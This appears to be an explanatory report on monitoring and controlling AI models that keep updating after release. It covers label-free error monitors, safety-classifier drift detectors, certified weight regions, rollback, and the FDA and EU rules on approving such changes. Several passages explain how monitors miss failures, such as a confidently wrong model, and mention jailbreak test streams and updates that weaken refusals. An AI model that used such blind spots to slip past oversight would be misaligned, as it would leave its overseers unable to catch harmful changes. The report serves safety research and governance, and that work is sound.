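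An operator without labels can't count errors, so the monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in. If a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 55%, its uncertainty is 45%. The monitor flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Some flagged answers are correct and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged

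The operator can measure only the first of these shares. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share flagged but correct is, on average, no larger than it was on the original data plus the share of errors that the monitor fails to flag. It follows that

error rate ≥ share flagged in use − share flagged but correct on the original data

For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is multiplied by a loss threshold, the value at which a loss starts to count as high. This factor drops out when answers are simply right or wrong.

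Suppose the monitor flags 30% of inputs in production and wrongly flagged 5% of inputs in the original data. The error rate in production is then at least 30% − 5% = 25%, or 22% after subtracting a margin of 3 percentage points for sampling error. If the original error rate was at most 12% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the limit is 17%. The 22% estimate exceeds this limit, which triggers the alarm.

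Updates can change how confident a model is, which would make a fixed uncertainty threshold unreliable. TENT, for example, trains a model to be more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer inputs even if errors increased. After every update, the monitor therefore runs the new model on 1,000 labelled examples set aside before release and chooses the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system stops adapting before it answers the current batch.

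Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. On photographs with severe artificial noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images from later years, where errors increased but remained within the limit.

The monitor also detected collapse, which the researchers caused deliberately by setting a very high learning rate. It raised an alarm soon after the model began to put every image in the same class. Collapse is hard to detect because a collapsed model can be very confident in its predictions. Recalibration probably explains why the monitor still worked. A collapsed model gets nearly all the retained examples wrong, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

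### When the alarm is wrong or silent

The monitor's central assumption concerns how many flagged answers are correct and how many unflagged ones are wrong. Counting these requires knowing the right answers, and an operator who knew them for a representative sample could estimate the error rate directly. Schirmer and colleagues checked the assumption on labelled test data and found that, for adapting models, it generally held after a short warm-up. That is good evidence for similar image models, but an operator without labels can't use it to confirm that the assumption holds today.

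The table uses the same invented limit of 17% and the same original data to show what can happen.

| | Correct alarm | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Flagged but correct | 8% | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 4% | 2% | 30% |
| True error rate | 26% | 12% | 35% |
| Monitor's estimate | at least 22% | at least 22% | at least 2% |

The assumption fails only in the middle column. In the last column it holds, and the estimate of "at least 2%" is true, but the model has become confidently wrong and the alarm doesn't go off. The mathematical guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect a failure. Schirmer and colleagues observed such a failure with methods that adapt only a model's last layer. Under a severe shift, uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones well enough, and the alarm failed.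 Measuring each image's distance from the model's typical example of a class worked better.

Averaging the error rate over the whole period since release also delays the alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 batches, and an update then raises it to 50%. The average passes 17% only after another 213 batches, even without allowing for sampling error.

A few true labels make the central assumption unnecessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2026) uses a second model to label the plentiful unlabelled data and a small labelled sample to correct that model's bias. For example, the second model's labels might imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled data and 9% on the labelled sample, where the true rate is 16%. Its labels therefore underestimate the error rate by about 7 percentage points,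 and the corrected estimate is 17%.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on image classification, a language model and a telecommunications system. They report more timely and accurate warnings than those from existing monitors, both with and without labelled data. The method monitors a fixed model, but Schirmer and colleagues had already shown how to extend a monitor that uses full labels to a model that adapts, so a similar extension seems feasible.

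Both guarantees assume that data points are independent, but in practice they often aren't. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting systems in which an adapter learns from its recent errors while a monitor tracks the same errors. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values and tend to be wrong together. In a simulation where nothing harmful happened, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Chat messages from one conversation, or about one news event, aren't independent either, although they don't overlap like this.

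Han and colleagues also found that the adapter's monitor could miss a lasting change, because the adapter adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. The adapter was less accurate than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons under two realistic arrangements for receiving the true values. An operator can detect both the lasting change and the adapter's lower accuracy by keeping a frozen copy running. Some automatic responses to an alarm also made the forecasts worse, so developers should test the responses along with the monitor.

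### Why rare safety failures are harder to monitor

Schirmer and colleagues tolerated an increase of five percentage points in classification error. Safety failures in a widely used chatbot are far rarer than five in 100. In OpenAI's data, the rate of replies with extremist content rose more than fivefold, from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, but this would add less than 0.004 percentage points to an overall error rate.

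Labelling a sample doesn't help much at these rates. If reviewers check 1,000 random replies and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that sends a million replies a day, that would be up to 3,000 harmful replies a day.

An automated grader can check far more replies, but its false alarms may outnumber the harmful replies it finds. Suppose 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 105 replies, of which about 100 are harmless. If an update doubled the number of harmful replies, the total would rise only to about 110, and ordinary variation could easily hide that increase.

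Uncertainty is also a poor measure of harm. When a classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, a low probability for its top answer suggests that the answer may be wrong. But a language model can write instructions for a weapon while assigning high probability to every word.

A more practical approach is to send a fixed set of harmful requests to a copy of the updated model. If refusals fall from 99% to 95%, failures on 500 requests rise from 5 to 25, which is easy to see. This test doesn't measure how often users receive harmful replies, since that also depends on what they ask. A simulation like OpenAI's could estimate that rate for the more common failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

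### Monitoring safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which many companies use as filters around their language models, can become less accurate even if their weights are frozen. Two papers from 2026 tested ways to notice this without labels.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the distribution of a classifier's latest scores with that of a reference sample. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the gap is 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest such gap passes a limit. Leong tested it in 800 runs, using four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts and known jailbreaks. The alarm sounded in every run, but in 106 it also sounded before the change or on a matching stream without one. In the other 694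 runs (86.8%), the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the change when the monitor used the latest 100 scores.

These streams switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is easier to detect than slow drift. The monitor also measures changes in scores rather than loss of accuracy, so the alarm would sound even if a wave of harmful prompts arrived and the classifier correctly gave them all high scores. One classifier's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed harmless text from several sources, including code and creative writing.

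Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to get closer to measuring accuracy by training probes on a classifier's activations to estimate whether each verdict disagrees with the operator's written policy. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The monitor raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common than usual. Counting blocked messages wouldn't reveal the same problem, because the count excludes harmful messages that the classifier misses.

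One test of the probe-based monitor gradually added an unfamiliar category of harm to the traffic of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%, about 7,300 items after the start. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A simpler monitor that compared classifier scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms in 90 runs, so the probes' advantage in detection is small.

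The probes are more useful for repairs. After an alarm, the operator labels some recent items, retrains the probes on them and uses the probes to correct the classifier's verdicts. The operator deploys a new version only if it passes a test on separate labelled items. Within a fixed labelling budget, this procedure restored performance to near its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels. Using a label-free alarm to decide when to collect labels is a reasonable way to combine the two.

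After each repair, the new mixture of traffic becomes the monitor's reference for what is normal. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several kinds of harm in sequence, the last kind never raised an alarm in two of the five sequences, because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful material that the new cases didn't stand out. Comparing each model only with its predecessor has the same weakness. Keeping the original reference as well would help in both cases.

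Neither paper tested a classifier that updates its own weights. With such a classifier, the operator would have to recalibrate the monitor after each update, as Schirmer and colleagues do, and run a frozen copy of it to separate the effect of new weights from that of new traffic.

### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists that, in the agency's view, supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; journal version May 2026), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable.

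The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement about a prohibited prompt that the checker can't verify. A checker here is a procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem's proof uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".

Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and output the prompt it was about. The program would need only some fixed code and about 20 bits for the number 1,000,000, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. But it would output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never accepts the statement for any prompt. The statement is still true for some prompts, because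 there are infinitely many prohibited prompts and only finitely many programs that short.

NIST concludes more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but it would be useless. For usable filters, the conclusion is plausible mainly because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

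The proof doesn't cover weight updates or how often guardrails fail, and it doesn't show that monitoring is enough to keep a system safe. NIST recommends that companies search for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It also doesn't support letting a model change its own weights on unlabelled data, because the updates NIST recommends are ones that people make in response to known attacks.

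### The cost of repeated tests

A developer can repeat some tests much more often than others. A test that collects ten answers to each of 500 harmful requests produces 5,000 answers. At Cursor's pace of up to 144 versions a month, testing every version would produce up to 720,000 answers, which a large company could generate and grade automatically. Tests in which experts measure how much a model helps with biological weapons take too much of people's time for anyone to run them 144 times a month.

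A developer could reasonably test refusals on every saved version of the model and have experts test it after a certain number of updates, or sooner if the more frequent tests showed a marked change. The developer could decide in advance how many updates, or how large a change, would trigger expert testing. The frequent tests should also include automated questions about specialist knowledge, because refusal tests alone could miss a growing dangerous ability.

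Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 144 tests a month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about seven a month. After investigating several false alarms, people may look less closely at the next alarm. Confidence sequences can control the total number of false alarms, but the developer will then notice real changes later.

Label-free monitoring requires extra computation. If a system updates after every 100 inputs and checks 1,000 retained examples after each update, the monitor processes ten times as many inputs as users send. Schirmer and colleagues found that using 100 retained examples caused little or no delay in detection, and they suggest recalibrating less often.

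### Keeping the tests out of the training data

Even if evaluators test only copies of the model, test material can reach the live one. Users sometimes paste published benchmark questions into a chat, and a model that trains on their messages will learn the wording. Its later results on those questions may then be a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Replaying recent traffic creates a similar problem, because conversations the model has already updated on no longer show how it responds to new messages. An operator could avoid this by reserving a small random share of conversations for tests and never training on them. With session-persistent or continual updates, the operator would have to exclude whole conversations from training, since later messages often repeat earlier ones.

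The labelled examples used to calibrate a monitor's alarm also need to be kept out of the model's training data. The malware detectors MORPH and ADAPT, for example, keep training on their original labelled data. If an operator calibrated a monitor on those examples, the model would make fewer errors on them than on new ones. There would then be too few errors to calibrate the monitor well, and its alarm threshold might be poor.

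Developers can also fit a system to its tests without training on them. If the model fails a refusal test and they adjust the learning rate until it passes, they may find a setting that works for the 500 requests in that test and few others. A second set of requests, used only to check the final setting, would show whether the improvement carries over. That set also becomes less useful each time they adjust the update rule after seeing its results, so they need new requests for as long as the model keeps learning.

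## Approving a range of changes in advance

Evaluators would have less retesting to do if they could approve a region of weights or a planned kind of change in advance, and the operator kept every update within it. Researchers have built a mathematical version of this for small models, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a legal version for medical devices.

### A region in which every model passes

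Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, begin by defining a safe update rule. Let φ be 1 when a model gets a test case wrong and 0 when it gets it right, so that the average of φ is the error rate. An update rule M takes the original weights θ and some new data D′, and returns a change to the weights. The rule is safe up to a limit δ if

average of φ for the weights θ + M(θ, D′) ≤ δ, for every possible D′

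The average is over the kind of data used in the original test. "Every possible D′" includes data chosen by an attacker and the case of no data at all, so the original model must meet the limit. If it does, a rule that never changes the weights also meets the limit, but it doesn't improve the model.

To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region of weights that contains the original ones and in which every point meets the limit. An operator can then use any update method. If an update would take the weights out of the region, the system moves them to the nearest point inside, a step known as projection.

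In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Take a model with two weights, f = wx + b, which has to output more than 1 when the input x is 1. The original weights are w = 2 and b = 0, so it outputs 2. Suppose the box lets w vary from 1.8 to 2.2 and b from −0.5 to 0.1. The outputs then range from

1.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.3 to 2.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 2.3

Every model in the box passes, although the calculation used only two of them.

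Suppose an update would set w to 2.5 and b to −0.3. Projection lowers w to 2.2 and leaves b unchanged, which gives an output of 1.9. The next update starts from these weights, and the system projects its result the same way. Even after 100,000 updates, the weights are still in the box and the output is at least 1.3.

For a network with several layers, the method calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer can produce and passes these interval bounds to the next layer. It then compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that test case right. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model once.

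Bakman and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such a guarantee, because it concerns black-box tests and this method examines the weights. Interval bounds distinguish between the two copies in the earlier example, which each multiplied their input by two weights and gave identical answers. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the balanced copy, with weights of 1 and 1, outputs between 0.81 and 1.21 for an input of 1. The unbalanced copy, with weights of 10 and 0.1, outputs between 0 and 2.02. An evaluator who needed the output to stay below 1.5 could approve this range of changes for the balanced copy but not for the unbalanced one.

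Restricting each weight to an interval is only useful for safety if someone has checked how the model behaves when its weights stay within those intervals. Liu and colleagues' in-cell method restricts weights this way, but its intervals come from rounding rather than from a calculation about behaviour, and a single update within them made a model worse at common-sense reasoning.

### Finding a box with room to learn

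Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find a box by starting at the original weights and gradually widening the bounds. A penalty grows whenever the worst case inside the box breaks the safety limit, which pushes the bounds back in. Each answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy has no useful gradient, and the search uses the probability of the right answer instead. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

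The boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search and were not the largest. As the search went on, it mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affect the output and kept those that affect it most almost fixed. The researchers therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. When an update arrives, the system can project the updated weights onto the nearest box or onto whichever box gives the lowest loss on the current data.

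Knowing something about the data to come also helps. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. The researchers used a small sample of that task to identify the weights it would need, fixed the other 82.5%, and searched for a box for the weights left free. Average accuracy rose to 73%. Without the sample, the best result was 39%, from fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task. Results varied widely between runs in both cases. An operator whose data drifts slowly could use last week's inputs as a rough preview of next week's, but would have to estimate the weights' importance without labels.

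### What a finite test costs

The definition of a safe rule refers to the average over all data of a certain kind, while evaluators have only a sample. They therefore have to leave a margin, which for a score between 0 and 1 is

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

Here N is the number of test cases and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To promise at least 90% accuracy, evaluators need a box in which the worst case scores 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

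One margin covers every future update that stays in the box, because the bound for each test case already allows for all the weights in the box. A developer who tests each new version separately adds another chance of error each time. For the margin to hold, the test cases must be an independent random sample. Evaluators should also certify the box on cases they didn't use to find it, because a box fitted to particular cases will suit them better than it suits new ones.

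Safeguards have a high required rate, so making the margin small enough takes many test requests. Suppose evaluators want to guarantee that a model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests. With 1,000 requests, even a perfect worst-case score would let them guarantee only 96.1%. To guarantee 99%, they would need about 15,000 requests and no failures. A more exact calculation for perfect scores reduces this to about 300, but a single failure would raise the number again.

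### Results on images and text

The experiments follow a common design in continual learning research, in which a model learns several tasks in turn and the researchers measure how well it still does the earlier ones. In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. The certified method was about as accurate on average as established methods without guarantees. With the certified method, the network also kept more of its ability on the first task when the question stayed the same (odd or even) and only the digits changed.

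On CIFAR-10, the small photographs that Sun and colleagues damaged for their tests, the researchers started with a trained 18-layer network and updated only its final part. The certified method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives when the network had to tell animals from vehicles in new pictures. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved in practice, which is normal for a worst-case figure. Every method struggled when each new task added more classes.

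Training also takes longer with the guarantee. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

Two further experiments used language models only to turn text into numbers. In the first, OpenAI's 3-large, Voyage-3 and three other models converted comments into lists of features, and a single layer of weights classified each comment as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, certified a box around it, and then updated it on each of five others, including one about hateful uses of emoji. The box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, and the guaranteed accuracy on the original data was often substantial. In the second, a similar classifier for the sentiment of English reviews adapted to other languages about as well as one trained with an established method, and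 occasionally better.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present this as evidence that such guarantees are possible in real language applications. It is good evidence for classifiers of this design. A company could use one as a filter around a chatbot, and the filter could adapt to new wording while keeping a guaranteed accuracy on the old wording. But the language models never changed in these experiments, so the results don't show that anyone could certify a box in which a chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests.

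### Why large models are harder

Interval bounds become less precise as a network gets deeper and wider, because they treat related quantities as if they could vary separately. Suppose the output of the two-weight model, which lies between 1.3 and 2.3, feeds two units that both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from 1.3 − 2.3 = −1 to 2.3 − 1.3 = 1, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that the copies are equal. Over many layers, such errors add up until the bounds are too wide to rule anything out.

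A change in an early layer affects every layer after it, so the search has to set very narrow limits on early layers to keep the bounds useful. In a deep network, the early layers may end up almost frozen, with most of the allowed change in the last few. Language models have dozens of layers and produce an answer one token at a time, so a certificate for refusals would have to track the uncertainty through every layer and every token. A single layer on top of fixed features avoids most of this difficulty, which is presumably why the text experiments used one.

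Even a perfect certificate covers only the behaviour and the data that evaluators specified. In the two-weight example, an input of 0.6 gives an output of 1.2 with the original weights, which passes the threshold of 1. Within the box, however, the output for that input could be as low as

1.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.58

The box was certified only for an input of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover an input of 0.6. Similarly, a malware detector certified on apps from 2014 would keep its accuracy on similar apps but might get worse at recognising malware from 2018. A certificate for refusals wouldn't cover new jailbreaks either.

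This limits how much certified regions can help with distribution shift, which is the reason for updating the model. They can stop an update from degrading behaviour the model already had, but they can't show that the update made the model better at anything. They are therefore most valuable for behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing to help with weapons.

### Resetting, adapters, penalties and rollback

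Operators of large language models have to rely on simpler measures for now. Several of these limit the updates, but none provably limits what the updated model does.

Resetting limits how far errors can build up, and the *RDumb* experiments showed that regular resets prevent long-run collapse in image models. Updating only an adapter limits the number of weights that change. Antonelli and colleagues' tests combined the two measures by updating only an adapter and discarding the updates after each answer. One update step still made some of the smaller models answer far more of the harmful requests.

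Both measures are still worth having, because a resetting system is easier to test and an adapter is easy to remove. Giving each customer a separate adapter also limits a harmful update to that customer. However, a reset has to be complete, because many training methods keep running averages of recent gradients, and if these aren't cleared, old inputs will still influence the next update.

Penalties on movement discourage the update rule from changing weights that matter. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds a term to the training loss:

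loss = self-supervised loss + (λ/2) × sum of [importance × (current weight − original weight)²]

A weight's importance is an estimate of how much the original task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this method as one of their comparisons, and it often did well.

Unlike a box, a penalty sets no fixed limit on how far a weight can move. Suppose λ times the importance of some weight is 2. If new data keeps applying a gradient of 0.8 to that weight, the weight settles 0.4 away from its original value, where the penalty's gradient cancels the data's. If the gradient is 8, it settles 4 away. Unusual or malicious data can therefore move a weight much further than ordinary data. The estimates of importance also depend on the task used to measure it. If a developer measured importance on general questions, weights that matter only for refusals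 would look unimportant and would be free to move.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and to be evaluated again if it moved further. Choosing that distance is difficult because the same movement in the weights can have very different effects, as the balanced and unbalanced copies show. A limit on weights alone could therefore allow a dangerous change or forbid a harmless one. A limit on behaviour, such as a maximum fall of one percentage point in refusals, would be more meaningful, but measuring it would again require repeated tests.

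The group also proposes separating a model into stable components, which hold its safety behaviour, and components that learn. This would be ideal if safety behaviour sat in identifiable places, but the group notes that current models have no separation between "safety weights" and "capability weights". It does not describe any of its proposals as fully developed.

The group also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each batch of updates. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusal, a program could check those 50 after every update. This might be faster than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But checking only whether a model recognises harmful requests would have missed the failures in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

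Rollback restores an earlier set of weights after something has gone wrong. It requires saved copies and some way of noticing the problem, such as the alarms discussed earlier. Suppose a company saves a version every five hours and discovers after ten days that its model has begun to help with malware. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the company can find the first bad version among the 48 saved with six tests, by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. It can then return to the version before that, which keeps the useful updates made before the fault.

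Rollback can't take back answers users have already received. The company also needs to know which inputs caused the fault, or the model may learn the same thing again. The Oxford group proposes requiring logs of what a model has learned in deployment, which would help identify those inputs, but a chatbot's logs would contain private conversations.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when a manufacturer wants to keep improving a device that uses AI. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

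FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan have three parts. The first describes each change, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The plans are optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

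The guidance covers devices ranging from those whose manufacturers update them once a year or less, which FDA describes as primarily "locked", to those that adapt continuously to new data during use. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries or "guardrails" for the range of automatic changes. A certified region would be a very precise guardrail, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention FDA's plans as a possible use for their method.

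One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. If the retrained version detects as many real emergencies as the original, within a margin fixed in advance, the manufacturer can release it, update the label and tell users.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this improvement, but the plan covers only specified changes. It doesn't mention predicting instability or include a method for testing it, so FDA would require a new application.

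FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. This would catch a slow decline that comparisons with the most recent version alone can miss. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change must not go ahead. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

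Continual updates are therefore within the scope of the rules, but the recommended process fits them badly. A scanner could train every night on the day's unlabelled images, but testing each update would still require labelled ones, because the manufacturer has to compare the device's answers with a reference, such as a diagnosis agreed by several doctors. The manufacturer could reuse one set of labelled images every night, or 365 times in a year. However, FDA asks what will stop developers from gradually learning about a test set that they use many times.

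FDA calls updates that differ between hospitals "local adaptations" and wants plans to explain which local conditions justify them. A device that learned separately in 200 hospitals would soon exist in 200 versions, each of which might need its own tests and user information. The agency also asks whether a manufacturer has criteria for rolling an update back.

If a device returns to its original weights after every image, its manufacturer might not need a plan for the updates, because FDA could review those weights and the update rule together as one fixed device.

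The FDA issued the current version of its recommendations in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). StarFish Medical, a device design company, confirms that the recommendations still cover models that update automatically.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

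The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems in medicine and other fields. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software for marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

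A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the text adopted in 2024 defines as either a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

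Continual updates can therefore be lawful without repeated assessments, if the provider has described them well enough. It is harder to say how much detail is enough, because a provider knows its update rule in advance but not the weights that the rule will produce. If the provider writes only that "the model will take one gradient step on each new application", the result is left open. It could instead promise that "the model's error rate will stay below 5% for applicants of every age group", but it would need a way to keep that promise, such as a certified region if the model is small enough.

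None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so providers have little official guidance on how to describe a change in advance.

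### General-purpose models

A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission treats a voluntary code of practice as a practical way to comply with them, but only harmonised standards give a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, concerns the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and to update the report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new risk assessment before the changed model reaches the market. Companies also update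 the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These commitments would cover continual updates, but it is unclear when they would require a new assessment. Switching on the updates is a deliberate change, so a company should assess the update rule first. It makes no separate decision about each later update, and it could never keep up if every one counted as a deliberate change. But if none of them counted, the company would have to reassess only after noticing a material change or when the six months were up. A model that updated every five hours could change almost 900 times in that period.

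Companies' safety frameworks have used other triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment of dangerous abilities once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability and major changes in how the company deployed an existing model.

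Companies revise these documents often, so the exact thresholds matter less than what they measure. The amount of computation used is a poor trigger for test-time training, because thousands of small steps use very little compared with the original training. The triggers based on accumulated fine-tuning are a better fit and could apply to a model that learns continually. But the companies designed them to catch growing abilities, and refusals can weaken much sooner. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, refusals weakened within 200 steps.
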